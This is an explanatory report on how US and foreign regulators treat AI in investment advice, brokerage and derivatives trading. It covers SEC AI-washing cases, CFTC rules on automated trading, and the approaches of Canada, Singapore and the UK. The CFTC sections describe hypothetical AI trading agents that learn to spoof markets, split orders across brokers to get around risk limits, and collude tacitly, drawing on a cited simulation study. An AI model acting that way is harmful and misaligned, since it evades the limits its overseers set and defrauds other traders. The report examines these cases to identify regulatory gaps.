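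The SEC announced its first two cases against investment advisers over their claims about AI on March 18, 2024. Delphia, based in Toronto, told the public between 2019 and 2023 that it used AI to analyze its retail clients' spending and social media data and that the results informed its investment algorithms. According to the law firm Vedder's summary of the SEC's order, Delphia used no such data in its investment process. Global Predictions, based in San Francisco, had called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor." *'AI washing' meets marketing rule, as SEC fines two advisers* (Wallace, 2024) reports that Delphia agreed to pay $225,000 and Global Predictions $175,000. Neither firm admitted or denied the charges, according to Reuters' *US SEC fines two investment advisers over AI claims* (2024).

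Later cases reached individuals and companies outside the advice business. In October 2024 the SEC settled with an adviser in the Rimar Capital group, and with its parent company, the chief executive and a board member, over false statements, including claims that the adviser used AI for automated trading (The 40 Act Blog, 2024). In January 2025 the SEC found that Presto Automation had misled investors about its AI system for taking drive-through orders, which relied heavily on people. In April 2025 it sued the founder of Nate, a shopping app, alleging that overseas workers had processed purchases that the founder said AI handled.

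These cases are fairly easy to prove because investigators can compare what a firm said with what its systems did. But they don't address most of the problem of conflicts of interest. The adviser with the trading app could truthfully advertise "AI-powered alerts" and comply with the Marketing Rule even if the alerts cost its clients money. The SEC has even less to compare when a firm says nothing about its AI.

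The SEC filed 348 enforcement actions of all kinds in the fiscal year ending September 2026, down from 583 two years earlier, according to WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026). The total includes two sweeps against firms accused of filing misleading Forms ADV, in which advisers describe their business and conflicts of interest. WilmerHale doesn't identify these as AI cases, but an adviser that falsely described its AI on the same form could face similar charges.

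The SEC still targets claims about AI. In November 2026 its enforcement director, David Woodcock, said staff were looking for at least two kinds of AI-related fraud, according to Law360's *The SEC Is Reading Your Corporate AI Disclosures*. One is using AI to deceive people on social media, and the other is failing to properly disclose a company's use of AI.

### The SEC's position in 2026

As of early December 2026, the SEC doesn't appear to have proposed a replacement for the conflicts rule or granted any exemption specific to AI in investment advice. The AI task force it created in August 2025 works on the agency's own use of AI. Most of the guidance available to advisers comes from SEC staff, whose statements aren't binding.

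In January 2026 Brian Daly, director of the SEC's Division of Investment Management, said that advisers could use AI to help decide how to vote clients' shares at company meetings. But he said they shouldn't let systems that can carry out their own recommendations replace human judgment (Bloomberg Law, *SEC Official Says Investment Advisors Can Use AI for Proxy Votes*, 2026). This is sensible but hard to apply when an adviser votes on thousands of resolutions a year, because an employee who approves the AI's choices in bulk may barely read them.

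On February 3 Daly asked fund companies how securities law should treat AI. Cadwalader's *Regulatory Developments in Digital Finance, February 2026* (2026) reports that Daly quoted a speech from 2005 to show how many questions about older technology the SEC still hadn't answered, including whether posting a document online counts as delivering it to investors. MFDF's *IM Director Daly Delivers Remarks on AI* (2026), from an association of fund directors, notes that the SEC also hadn't clarified which electronic communications an adviser must keep, and that liability remained managers' main worry.

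By October, the division's director was telling advisers not to wait for AI guidance, according to The Professions Cloud's *The SEC Says Don't Wait for AI Guidance* (2026). That is reasonable as legal advice, since the fiduciary duty already applies, but it is less helpful to an adviser deciding how much testing is enough.

The SEC publishes annual examination priorities, which list what its examiners plan to look at. For fiscal 2026, they planned to check whether firms' claims about AI were accurate and whether firms' controls matched their disclosures, according to the law firm Dorsey (2025). They also planned to check whether algorithms gave advice that suited investors' profiles, according to the compliance consultancy Vigilant (2025). The trading app could fail that check if it sent the same prompts to a retiree as to an active trader.

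The SEC released its fiscal 2027 exam priorities on October 23, 2026. Hunter (2026), in *Six Takeaways From the SEC's 2027 Exam Priorities*, cites the law firm Morrison Foerster's observation that the emphasis has moved from what firms say about their AI to how they protect themselves against AI-enabled threats. Examiners will test whether firms are ready for AI-written phishing messages and for faked voices and video. For example, an employee might get a voicemail in the chief executive's voice ordering an urgent transfer.

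Examiners will still give priority to whether financial incentives undermine the impartiality of advisers' advice, Almazora reports. An examiner can ask an adviser what its notification system is trained to maximize even if the priorities don't mention AI, and the answer would reveal the conflict in the trading app. In the announcement, the SEC (2026) quoted Atkins on "emerging risks" and "evolving business practices" in general, without mentioning AI.

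Examiners are also asking how firms train and supervise staff who use AI, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC examination requests reveal a focus on technology and training* (2026). They plan to use AI themselves, and a new Office of Super Intelligence and Analytics should help enforcement staff spot anomalies and review documents faster. Better tools could help the SEC find harmful prompts by comparing millions of messages with the trades that followed, if firms have kept the messages.

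### What the older duties leave open

The clearest gap concerns the prompts that brokers' apps send to customers. A prompt that is not a recommendation falls outside Regulation Best Interest, and FINRA's rule on communications covers whether the message is fair and accurate. A broker can therefore train software to find which accurate messages, such as "Tech shares are moving fast today," produce the most trades, and no federal rule expressly requires the broker to check how those trades affect customers.

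Consent is the weak point in the rules for advisers. A client who accepts a long disclosure to open an account has probably not understood that software will keep experimenting to find out what makes them trade. The legal requirement for informed consent may in principle rule this out, but the SEC would have to establish that case by case.

New fee arrangements could widen the problem. The SEC has proposed letting advisers charge performance-based fees more widely, with comments due on December 7, according to AiSeek's *SEC sets November 9 roundtable on machine-readable data and Super Intelligence* (2026). An adviser that takes 20% of any gain on a $10,000 account and bears none of the losses would earn $100 from a steady investment that returns 5%. An investment with an equal chance of gaining 30% or losing 20% has the same average return before fees, but the adviser would earn $600 half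 the time and nothing otherwise, or $300 on average. Software trained on fee revenue would learn to prefer the riskier investment. The proposal would add disclosures about performance fees, but an adviser could make them all without examining what its software had learned.

The 2023 proposal covered only registered advisers and broker-dealers, so a developer whose general-purpose chatbot answers questions about shares would have been outside it unless the developer had to register as either. In June 2026, Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee asked Atkins for the SEC's view of brokerage and advice provided through AI agents. They raised investor protection, brokers' responsibilities and "the accountability of AI developers," according to Law360's *Dem Lawmakers Probe SEC On Brokerage AI Agents*. If a customer's own agent, built by the developer of a general-purpose chatbot,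 reads a broker's prompt and places the trade, the broker can argue that it made no recommendation, and the developer can argue that it isn't an adviser.

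## Derivatives markets: the CFTC and automated trading

A derivative is a contract whose value depends on the price of something else, such as corn, oil or a stock index. The CFTC oversees futures and most swaps in the United States. Computer programs were placing a large share of futures orders years before ChatGPT, so the CFTC's rules already account for trading software, though they are less suited to software that changes its own strategy.

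### One order, from instruction to clearing house

Suppose a food manufacturer will need 500,000 bushels of corn next spring and tells its AI agent to protect the company against a price rise. The agent chooses corn futures, which fix a price now for delivery later, and orders 100 contracts of 5,000 bushels each.

The order goes first to a futures commission merchant, a broker that holds customers' money for derivatives trading. An exchange then matches it with a seller. Finally, a clearing house takes on each side's obligation to the other, so neither loses money if the other defaults.

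| Point | Main controls | Who is responsible | How a self-changing agent strains them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | The customer's limits on products, size and losses | The manufacturer, and possibly the agent's supplier | The agent may drift from protection into speculation |
| Broker | Automatic checks of orders against risk limits; supervision of accounts | The futures commission merchant | The limits suit the strategy the broker reviewed, which the agent may have dropped |
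| Exchange | Checks on price and size, caps on message traffic, trading pauses, surveillance | The exchange | Surveillance may not recognize a new trading pattern |
| Clearing house | Margin (a deposit against losses) and limits on each member's risk | The clearing house and its member brokers | Positions may change faster than margin calculations |

At the first point, the manufacturer is responsible for its own trading. The agent's supplier might also have duties, because anyone paid to advise others on futures generally has to register with the CFTC as a commodity trading advisor. Advisers are exempt if they neither direct clients' accounts nor tailor their advice. An agent that studies the manufacturer's needs and places its trades does both, but the supplier could argue that it sells a tool rather than advice.

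If the AI agent belonged to the broker, the broker would need the customer's authorization to trade. Under CFTC Regulation 166.2, the customer can approve a specific trade or give the broker written permission to trade without asking each time. Unlike FINRA's equivalent rule, the regulation doesn't require the customer to name an individual who will exercise that discretion, so it suits an AI agent better.

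The broker's checks are the first defense against a gross mistake. If the agent orders 1,000 contracts instead of 100, a fall of ten cents a bushel costs the manufacturer $500,000 instead of $50,000. Regulation 1.73 requires brokers that clear trades to set risk limits for each customer and to use automated means to screen automated orders. If the limit were 200 contracts, the broker's software would reject the order in a fraction of a second. Regulation 166.3 requires registered firms to supervise diligently how their employees and agents handle customers' accounts. In that regulation, "agents" means people and companies acting for the firm. The regulation also covers persons "performing a similar function," and it is debatable whether software could ever count as such a person.

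The exchange sees more of the market than any single broker because it receives orders from all of them. It can also stop a chain reaction by pausing trading. In the "flash crash" of May 6, 2010, an investment company's program set out to sell 75,000 stock index futures, worth about $4.1 billion, at a pace based on trading volume and regardless of price. According to the joint report by CFTC and SEC staff, prices stabilized after the exchange paused trading for five seconds. The pause was automatic, so no one first had to understand what the program was doing.

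If a customer can't pay a loss, its broker must. Clearing houses collect margin that must cover potential losses with at least 99% confidence over the time they would need to close a position. They estimate these losses largely from past prices, so they could set margin too low if many AI agents learned similar strategies and all sold at once.

### When yesterday's tests describe another strategy

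An ordinary trading program changes when a programmer changes it, and a firm can test the new version before release. An agent that retrains every night produces a new version each morning. If a full test takes two weeks, ten versions will have traded before the first results arrive. A firm can avoid this by freezing the agent between tests, but the agent will then learn more slowly.

Fixed limits are more reliable because they don't depend on understanding the strategy. An agent that can never hold more than 200 corn contracts can't lose more than $100,000 on a ten-cent move. But it can learn to get around badly designed limits. If the broker caps each order at 200 contracts without capping the total, the agent may find that five orders in a row all go through. If it has accounts at two brokers with a cap of 500 each, it can build a position of 1,000, and each broker will see only a customer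 within its limit. The exchange can add the accounts together if it knows they belong to the same customer.

Limits also do little to stop misleading orders that are small and well priced. A broker's software that checks size and credit can't easily detect whether an order is part of an attempt to deceive other traders.

### Regulation Automated Trading and its replacement

The CFTC once planned much more detailed rules on automated trading. In November 2015 it proposed Regulation Automated Trading, which would have required controls at the trading firm, its broker and the exchange. Firms would have had to limit the size and frequency of their orders, test their algorithms before using them, monitor them during trading and be able to cancel orders quickly. Many firms that traded only their own money through direct connections to an exchange would have had to register with the CFTC for the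 first time.

The most disputed part concerned source code. Firms would have had to keep a record of their code and its changes, which the CFTC and the Justice Department could have inspected without a subpoena. Trading firms objected strongly because they regard their code as their most valuable secret. In November 2016 the CFTC offered a compromise under which it would have needed a subpoena or a special order from the commissioners to see the code. The compromise would also have limited the new registration requirement to firms averaging at least 20,000 contracts a day and cut the levels of control from three to two.

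The agency never adopted either version. It withdrew the whole plan in June 2020 and proposed three short principles for exchanges, which it adopted that December as Regulation 38.251(e) to (g). An exchange must:

- have rules for its participants that prevent, detect and mitigate disruptions linked to electronic trading
- put every electronic order through its own pre-trade risk controls for the same purpose
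- promptly tell CFTC staff about significant disruptions to its platform

The principles cover an order from a language model as fully as one from a 2015 algorithm, and an exchange can tighten its controls without waiting for the CFTC to write a rule. The source code requirement is less suited to neural networks, whose behavior depends mostly on millions or billions of learned numbers. An inspector could read all the code and still not know how the agent would trade.

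But the CFTC gave up two ideas that would be useful now. One was requiring firms to test algorithms, and any changes to them, before use, which would have forced firms to decide how to handle an agent that retrains itself. The other was requiring more trading firms to register. The duty to supervise diligently applies only to registered firms, although the CFTC can still pursue unregistered ones for manipulation. The principles also leave much to exchanges, which earn fees on each trade and may hesitate to restrict their busiest customers, although a serious disruption would hurt their business too.

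### The 2024 review and its five recommendations

The CFTC began addressing AI specifically on January 25, 2024, when its staff requested comment on how firms in its markets were using AI and what risks they saw. That May, a subcommittee of the CFTC's Technology Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, completed a report with five recommendations. The full committee met on May 2 to hear presentations on subjects including the Federal Reserve's use of AI and NIST's risk framework, according to the CFTC's *Minutes of the May 2, 2024, Meeting* (2024).

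The subcommittee admitted that it had little direct knowledge of which CFTC-registered firms were using AI. It quoted a survey in which 99% of leaders in financial services reported some use of the technology, but that figure doesn't separate email assistants from trading agents. Firms that disclosed their use of AI did not always explain what kind they had or what it did. The subcommittee's first recommendation was therefore to find out which firms were using AI, what kind, and for what purpose.

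| Recommendation | Output the subcommittee had in mind | What had happened by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Hold a public roundtable and consult registered firms | A picture of how firms use AI and how it may affect markets | Staff consulted firms in 2024; the first public forum on AI agents took place in October 2026 |
| 2. Consider an AI risk management framework based on NIST's | Possibly a proposed rule | No proposed rule found |
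| 3. List the existing rules that bear on AI and analyze the gaps | Staff guidance or a proposed rule | A staff advisory in December 2024 covered existing rules; no published gap analysis found |
| 4. Align AI policy with the SEC, Treasury and other agencies | Meetings and cooperation | A private regulators' roundtable in 2025; wider cooperation with the SEC in 2026, with no joint AI policy found |
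| 5. Join outside discussions of AI and build staff expertise | A larger budget for AI services and staff | A chief AI officer from May 2024, then large staff losses |

The third recommendation produced the most direct result. On December 5, 2024, CFTC staff issued an advisory reminding exchanges, clearing houses, brokers and other registered firms that existing law applies when they use AI. It gave examples of AI uses for each type of firm, from matching trades and watching for manipulation to calculating risk and dealing with customers. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Reviewing 2024 CFTC AI Initiatives and Looking Ahead*, the advisory urges firms to assess their AI risks and update their policies. In *Statement of Chairman Rostin Behnam on the Staff Advisory*, Behnam (2024) called the advisory "a measured first step" and an example of the agency's technology-neutral approach.

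The advisory identified the duties firms should consider but did not explain how to meet them. For example, it indicated that a broker's risk program must cover an AI agent, but gave no guidance on how often to retest an agent that learns. A gap analysis would have had to address that question.

On the fourth recommendation, regulators at the 2025 roundtable discussed AI, cyber risk and outside suppliers (Johnson, 2025, *Statement of CFTC Commissioner Johnson*). They met under the Chatham House Rule, which forbids participants to reveal who said what. Private meetings may encourage officials to speak frankly, but firms need to see a policy before they can comply with it. The CFTC and SEC have since signed a memorandum of understanding. The joint projects listed in *Keynote Remarks At FINRA 2026 Annual Conference* (Selig, 2026) dealt with matters such as swap reporting, crypto assets and enforcement.

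The CFTC made early progress on the fifth. Its first chief AI officer, Ted Kaouk, took charge of the agency's own AI strategy in May 2024. *Commodity Futures Trading Commission Compliance Plan for OMB Memoranda M-24-10* (Kaouk, 2024) included plans to publish an inventory of the agency's AI and set up a governance framework for it.

### The workplan and the missing survey

A second panel, the Market Risk Advisory Committee, had started its own work on AI. Its subcommittee on the future of finance approved a preliminary workplan on March 15, 2024, and presented it to the full committee on April 9. A CFTC (2024) transcript records the discussion. Gary Kalbaugh, a lawyer at the bank ING, explained that the subcommittee wanted to survey the use of AI in CFTC markets and then consider recommendations, which could include new rules, new guidance or no change. It would look at:

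- whether firms should have to explain the main features and risks of their models
- whether AI needs extra testing, for example of whether a firm can reproduce an output for a regulator
- whether senior managers understand AI well enough to supervise it
- whether too much computing power or intellectual property is in too few hands

One member asked the subcommittee to talk to the Federal Reserve about what validation should mean for AI, since the bank guidance in effect at the time was written when models were simpler. Jennifer Han of the Managed Funds Association, which represents hedge funds, asked why the workplan was necessary when the CFTC was already collecting comments. Kalbaugh answered that a committee could hold a broader conversation than the formal comment process allowed.

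Accounts differ on whether the committee adopted the workplan. *Industry warns CFTC against rushing to regulate AI for trading*, an article in Risk.net, reported that a vote on the workplan was "pulled" amid calls to avoid duplicating other agencies' rules. It quoted Han as arguing that regulators should first look at the existing framework, which might already be sufficient. But Commissioner Kristin Johnson, who sponsored the committee, told a conference on April 10 that it had adopted the workplan the day before, according to the CFTC (2024) text of her speech. The CFTC agenda for the committee's December 2024 meeting gave the subcommittee ten minutes to present and listed no vote on its work.

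The vote mattered little because an advisory committee's workplan is not binding, but losing the survey would matter more. Han's concern about duplicate rules was reasonable, but a survey would not have added any, and it could have shown whether the existing rules were enough. The CFTC does not appear to have published such a survey since, so it still has no public count of how many firms let AI choose trades or how many of those systems keep learning after launch.

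### Selig's rule review and the forum on agents

Michael Selig, who became CFTC chairman in December 2025, has made reviewing the agency's whole rulebook a priority. In Selig (2026), *Testimony Of CFTC Chairman Michael S. Selig Before The U.S. House Committee*, he described work to remove outdated rules and promised regulation "tailored to material risks, no more and no less." The prepared testimony did not mention AI. In October he discussed whether rules adopted after the 2008 financial crisis had gone "too far," according to Law360's *CFTC's Selig Says Agency Is Building AI To Police Markets*. In a May 2026 fintech order, the president also told the CFTC to look for rules that hold new firms back.

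Yet Chairman Selig also said on May 12 that the CFTC might introduce new rules on the use of AI by exchanges and other regulated firms (Corso, 2026, *CFTC's Selig Says AI Regulations May Be On The Horizon*). WatersTechnology's *AI governance rules coming soon, says CFTC chair* reports that he was thinking of higher-risk uses such as trading and financial advice. The CFTC was already meeting firms that wanted to put AI into advisory software and exchange systems, and Selig expected many new tools that let people develop trading strategies through a chat window.

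The CFTC can pursue both aims in one review that looks for burdens and gaps. It would have to examine how each rule works with AI, as its advisers recommended in 2024.

The new chairman's advisers have had other priorities. The CFTC's Innovation Advisory Committee first met on August 20, 2026, with crypto assets, AI and prediction markets on the agenda, according to Cooley's *CFTC's Innovation Advisory Committee Holds Inaugural Meeting* (2026). John Lothian News reports that two members urged the agency to speed up rules for derivatives on computing power, which companies could use to protect themselves against changes in data center costs. One of them, Don Wilson of the trading firm DRW, also wanted AI developers to release their newest models as soon as possible, arguing that this would reduce risk to markets.

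In September the CFTC (2026) announced a series of public roundtables called the Frontier Forum, beginning on October 28 with AI and "agentic finance." The agency's Innovation Task Force, which it set up in March, organized two sessions. The first covered how AI could change trading, price setting and risk management. Panelists in the second were to discuss which CFTC requirements might apply when an agent trades on someone's behalf, according to EconoTimes' *CFTC to Examine Super Intelligence Trading Agents at Oct. 28 Forum* (2026). Company founders made up much of the panel.

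EconoTimes' *CFTC Chair Selig Raises Accountability Questions for Crypto-Trading Agents* (2026) reports that Selig asked how the rules apply to software that trades crypto for its users and who is accountable for what it does. He used the example of a refrigerator that stakes Ether, meaning it commits units of a digital currency to help run a network in return for a reward. If the refrigerator loses its owner's savings, the owner, the manufacturer, the developer of its model and the trading platform could each blame another. Selig promised a "grounded" approach that was mindful of the risks and asked the industry for its views, according to Law360's *CFTC's Selig Vows 'Grounded' Oversight Of Agentic Finance*.

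By early December 2026, the CFTC did not appear to have followed the forum with a formal request for comment or a proposed rule on AI.

### Fewer people and more surveillance software

The CFTC has fewer people to do this work. It had 708 full-time employees at the end of fiscal 2024 and about 543 in the spring of 2026, according to *CFTC Turns to AI as Staff Shrinks, Commodities Trading Evolves*. Selig told Congress that the loss was about 20%, but those figures imply 23%. Meanwhile, crypto assets and prediction markets have added to the agency's work.

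Selig wants AI to fill part of the gap. Bankless, a crypto news outlet, reports that the CFTC is building systems to monitor trading and to review crypto firms' applications for registration. The systems could push incomplete or non-compliant applications to the back of the line without human review. This is low-risk when a form lacks a signature, but riskier when the software flags an unusual business as non-compliant, because the applicant may wait months without learning that no person has read the application.

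AI is suited to surveillance because no team of people could read every order, but people still have to investigate what it flags. Suppose the software examines a million sequences of orders a day and wrongly flags 0.1% of the honest ones. Investigators who spend 15 minutes on each false alarm would need about 250 hours a day, the full working time of 31 people. The CFTC could set the software to flag fewer sequences, but the software would then miss more manipulation. Software trained on past cases will also be best at detecting the methods human manipulators have used, and a trading agent that learns may find different ones.

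### Spoofing without a spoofer

Even if the CFTC's software catches a suspicious pattern, the agency may be unable to prove a violation. Spoofing, which Congress banned in 2010, means bidding or offering "with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution." The CFTC wrote in 2013 guidance that recklessness isn't enough to violate the ban.

Suppose an agent has 50 corn contracts to sell. It places a visible order to buy 500 just below the market price. Other traders see strong demand and raise their bids by a quarter of a cent, the smallest step allowed. The agent sells its 50 contracts at the better price, gaining $625, and cancels the large order. Even with a 1% chance that the large order fills first and loses a cent a bushel, or $25,000, the trick earns about $369 on average. An agent rewarded for profit could discover this by trial and error, without any data labeled "spoofing"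 or a person suggesting it.

Prosecutors usually prove intent from people's words and actions. Michael Coscia, the first person convicted of criminal spoofing in the United States, had hired a programmer to build his trading software, and the programmer testified that Coscia wanted large orders that would act as a decoy. An AI agent that spoofs might have been given only the instruction "sell at the best price you can get."

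The pattern of orders is weaker evidence. A high cancellation rate proves little, because honest market makers (firms that continually offer to buy and sell) also cancel most of their orders as prices move. The evidence is stronger if the agent repeatedly cancels its large orders as soon as its small orders on the other side fill, because that shows what the large orders accomplish. A jury can infer a human trader's purpose from this pattern, but when an agent placed the orders, it is unclear whose purpose the jury would be inferring.

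An AI agent built on a language model may write out a plan such as "place a large bid, then withdraw it." The plan looks like intent, but it may not reflect what produced the order, and the agent isn't a person the CFTC can sue. The Commodity Exchange Act makes a company responsible for what its employees and agents do within the scope of their work. But the provision attributes one person's conduct to another, and when an AI agent places the bid, there may be no person who meant to cancel it.

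The law still offers the CFTC several routes:

| Route | Mental state required | Likely difficulty with a self-taught agent |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing ban | Intent to cancel | Nobody may have had it |
| Price manipulation (Rule 180.2) | Specific intent to create an artificial price | The same |
| Fraud-based manipulation (Rule 180.1) | Intent or recklessness | The firm may not have known that the agent could do this |
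| Duty to supervise (Regulation 166.3) | None | Covers only registered firms, and the firm may have supervised reasonably |
| Exchange rules | Some prohibit reckless disruption | Penalties apply only to those under the exchange's jurisdiction |

But if the firm's compliance staff receive an alert about the corn trades and the firm leaves the agent running, the CFTC can argue that the firm was reckless, and perhaps that it adopted the strategy as its own. This creates an unfortunate incentive for a firm not to review its agent's trading, because a firm that never analyzes the agent's cancellations may be in a stronger legal position on intent than one that does. However, ignoring an obvious danger can itself be reckless.

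Congress could remove intent from the definition and ban orders that have a misleading effect. That would cover the agent, but it could also cover market makers that mislead others by canceling large orders because of sudden news, and they might respond by offering to trade less. A narrower solution would be to require firms to test trading agents for known manipulative patterns before and during use. The CFTC could then penalize a firm for failing to test, without having to determine the agent's intent. Had the CFTC adopted Regulation Automated Trading, it could have added this requirement there.

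### Trading algorithms that learn to collude

Several agents can harm a market together even if no single agent's orders look suspicious. The economists Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji simulated this in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025). In their model, a few speculators know what an asset is worth, other traders buy and sell at random, and a market maker sets the price after seeing only the total orders. The speculators use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and gradually favors those that have worked best. The speculators can't communicate, and nobody programs them to cooperate.

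A simplified example shows what two speculators could gain by cooperating. Both know that an asset is worth $12 more than its price, and each unit they buy raises the price by $1.

| | Units bought | Profit left on each unit | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 4 each | $4 | $16 each |
| Both hold back | 3 each | $6 | $18 each |
| One breaks ranks | 4.5 and 3 | $4.50 | $20.25 and $13.50 |

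Both speculators earn more by holding back than by competing, but each can gain $2.25 once by buying more while the other holds back. If the other responds by competing for the next two rounds, the cheat earns $2 less in each and ends up worse off. If both believe the other would respond this way, that can keep them at three units each. The market price then rises by $6 instead of $8, so other investors trade at worse prices and the price reflects less of what the speculators know.

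Dou, Goldstein and Ji found that the algorithms reached profits above the competitive level in two ways. When there was little random trading and prices were not very efficient, they learned to use the kind of threat described above. They couldn't see each other's orders, so they used the price as a signal. An unexpectedly large move suggested that one of them had traded too aggressively, so the others also traded aggressively for a time before holding back again.

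When there was a lot of random trading, the algorithms couldn't read the price that way, yet their profits stayed high because they shared a flaw in how they learned. Bad luck loses more money on a large trade than on a small one. After a run of bad luck, an algorithm underestimated the value of large trades and stopped making them, so it never corrected the error. After a run of good luck, it overestimated their value but kept making them, and the later results soon corrected the estimate. All the algorithms therefore became too cautious, which had the same effect as an agreement.

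Neither route fits American law well. Antitrust law's main ban on collusion requires an agreement, and the algorithms trade without one. The CFTC would again have to show intent or recklessness to prove manipulation, and a cautious order is not deceptive.

There are good reasons to doubt that real markets work like the simulation. The simulated algorithms were simple and learned over a very large number of rounds in a market whose basic conditions never changed, while real traders face new rivals, new rules and changing news. The simulation also had only a few speculators, and they were similar. In a busy market such as stock index futures, a newcomer could profit by trading more aggressively than the cautious group, and each extra competitor makes it harder for the group to stay cautious. Firms also replace algorithms that make avoidable mistakes, which should weaken the second mechanism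 in particular.

These objections are weaker in thinly traded contracts with only a few well-informed firms, or when many firms buy agents that are based on the same language model and trained in similar ways. The simulation shows that collusion can arise without a plan, but not how often it does. The CFTC could look for signs of the first mechanism in its own data by checking whether the same few traders become aggressive after an unexplained price move and then hold back together. The second mechanism would be harder to find, because traders who are merely too cautious don't punish one another and then go back to holding back.

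## What supervisors in other countries chose

Supervisors outside the United States have also had to decide whether rules written before ChatGPT suit AI. Canada broadened its guideline on models, Singapore wrote guidelines specifically for AI, the United Kingdom kept its general duties, and the European Union passed a statute. All four approaches can cover generative AI and AI agents, whereas the US banking agencies left both out of their model guidance.

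| | Main instrument | Legal force | Generative AI and agents | Date of effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Guideline E-23 on model risk management | Supervisory expectations | Covered by a broad definition of a model, but not named | May 1, 2027 |
| Singapore | Guidelines on AI Risk Management | Supervisory expectations | Covered by name | October 7, 2027 and October 7, 2028 |
| United Kingdom | Model risk principles; Consumer Duty; Senior Managers Regime | The principles are expectations; the other two bind firms | Covered, but not named | All in force by May 2024 |
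| European Union | AI Act, alongside banking law | Binding, with fines | Depends on the use; scoring individuals for credit is high-risk | December 2, 2027 for high-risk uses |

### Canada: a wider definition of a model

Canada's prudential supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), treats AI as a kind of model. It published its final guideline on September 11, 2025, according to the law firm Blakes, seven months before the US agencies revised theirs.

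OSFI's *Guideline E-23* defines a model as an application of assumptions or statistical techniques, "including AI/ML methods," that processes input data to generate results. The American definition covers only complex methods that produce quantitative estimates. In Canada the results don't have to be numbers, so a chatbot's answer about a fee or a language model's reading of a payslip should qualify. Some institutions complained that the definition was too broad. In the letter accompanying the final text, Munipalle replied that OSFI had left it "intentionally broad" and expected institutions to match their effort to each model's risk rating.

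The rating limits the paperwork that a broad definition would otherwise create for banks. A bank records six basic facts about every model it identifies, such as its owner and origin. If a model's risk is more than negligible, the bank records eleven more, including the version, the approved uses and the date of the next review. The rating also determines how often and how deeply independent reviewers examine the model.

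OSFI's risk rating takes into account a model's autonomy and its effect on customers. An agent that refuses loans by itself should therefore receive a higher risk rating than an equally accurate model that advises a loan officer. OSFI also expects banks to track version updates from outside the bank, prepare for models that reset their own parameters, and plan for a model becoming unavailable. In April 2026, the US agencies dropped their advice on contingency plans for vendor models.

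The new version extends beyond deposit-takers to all federally regulated institutions, including insurers, according to a summary published by Mondaq. OSFI can consider a bank's departures from the new version when rating the bank, even though it isn't legislation. American examiners may not criticize a bank solely for departing from the US guidance.

A broad definition means the chatbot must be included in the inventory, but it doesn't explain how a reviewer should test it. OSFI expects reviewers to assess conceptual soundness and explainability, which are as hard to judge for a language model in Canada as in the United States. OSFI also doesn't specify how many tests without a failure are enough. The advantage of the Canadian approach is that someone independent has to give an answer and take responsibility for it.

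### Singapore: guidelines for AI itself

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial supervisor, proposed separate guidelines on AI in November 2025 and issued the final version on October 7, 2026. The guidelines apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI (Tan, 2026, *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*). That includes generative AI and agents, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation.

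Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) summarizes MAS's four main expectations: firms should assign clear responsibility for AI risks, manage those risks throughout a system's life, manage the risks of AI from outside suppliers, and do all this in proportion to the risk. MAS expects boards and senior managers to set a risk appetite, whereas the OCC tells American banks they don't need a separate one for AI.

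Under the 2025 draft, a firm would rate each use of AI on its impact, its complexity and how heavily the firm relies on it. This differs from the OCC's principle of putting consequences before sophistication. A simple agent that pays invoices would score high on impact and reliance but low on complexity, so a firm that averaged the three ratings could underrate the agent.

The guidelines give firms until October 2027 to meet the expectations on oversight and risk management systems, and until October 2028 to meet those on AI life cycle controls and staff skills. The order makes sense, because a firm has to know which AI systems it has before it can test them. But a customer could deal with an AI agent for two years before MAS expects the full set of controls on it.

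MAS has published a more specific paper on AI agents, but it carries less force. The July information paper sets out Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR), a framework MAS developed with financial firms, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026). Fintech News Singapore reports that the framework is for agents that act on their own, for instance by starting payments or approving credit applications. It covers what an agent may do, how the firm checks each proposed action before the agent carries it out, and which records the firm keeps.

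Suppose an agent may approve loans of up to $10,000. If it tries to approve one for $12,000, the software stops it and sends the case to a person. Advance tests can miss rare failures, but this check applies to every loan. It wouldn't stop a foolish loan of $9,000, though, so the bank still has to test the agent's judgment.

SAFR is neither guidance nor a supervisory expectation. Fintech News Singapore reports that MAS did not commit itself when asked whether SAFR could become mandatory. Tan writes that MAS will consult the industry in 2027 on what further guidance on agents would be useful.

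### The United Kingdom: general duties and a debate about waiting

Britain divides financial supervision between the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). The PRA's five principles for model risk took effect in May 2024. Their definition of a model covers qualitative as well as numerical outputs, so a language model can count as one. But the principles apply only to banks that have permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models, which leaves out many smaller banks.

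The FCA has no AI rules and relies mainly on two general regimes. Its Consumer Duty, in force since July 2023, requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers and to monitor whether they do. The Senior Managers Regime makes named executives personally accountable for their parts of the business. The FCA calls its reliance on these two regimes "critical" to keeping pace with change.

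If a bank's chatbot misstates fees, an American examiner may be unable to make the bank fix it. The FCA can start from the poor outcome for customers and ask a named executive what they did to prevent it. The risk to that executive's career partly addresses FINRA's difficulty in deterring misconduct by software that holds no license.

In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticized the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury for taking a "wait-and-see" approach to AI, and warned that this exposed consumers and the financial system to potentially serious harm. The committee called for AI-specific stress tests. It also wanted the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of the year on how consumer protection rules apply to AI and what senior managers should know about the AI systems they are responsible for.

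Later that month the FCA opened a review of its own, led by Sheldon Mills, an outgoing executive director. According to the FCA's *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (2026), the premise was that firms and consumers would delegate more financial decisions to AI. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), published on July 6, 2026, is organized around four shifts: in firms, in how consumers deal with them, in competition, and in financial crime and cyber risk.

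According to *The Mills Review*, by the law firm CMS, Mills found the existing framework broadly sound but likely to come under strain as AI moves from assisting people to acting for them. For example, the Consumer Duty requires firms to communicate in a way that customers understand, but if a customer's own AI agent compares 40 loans and picks one, only software reads the bank's explanation.

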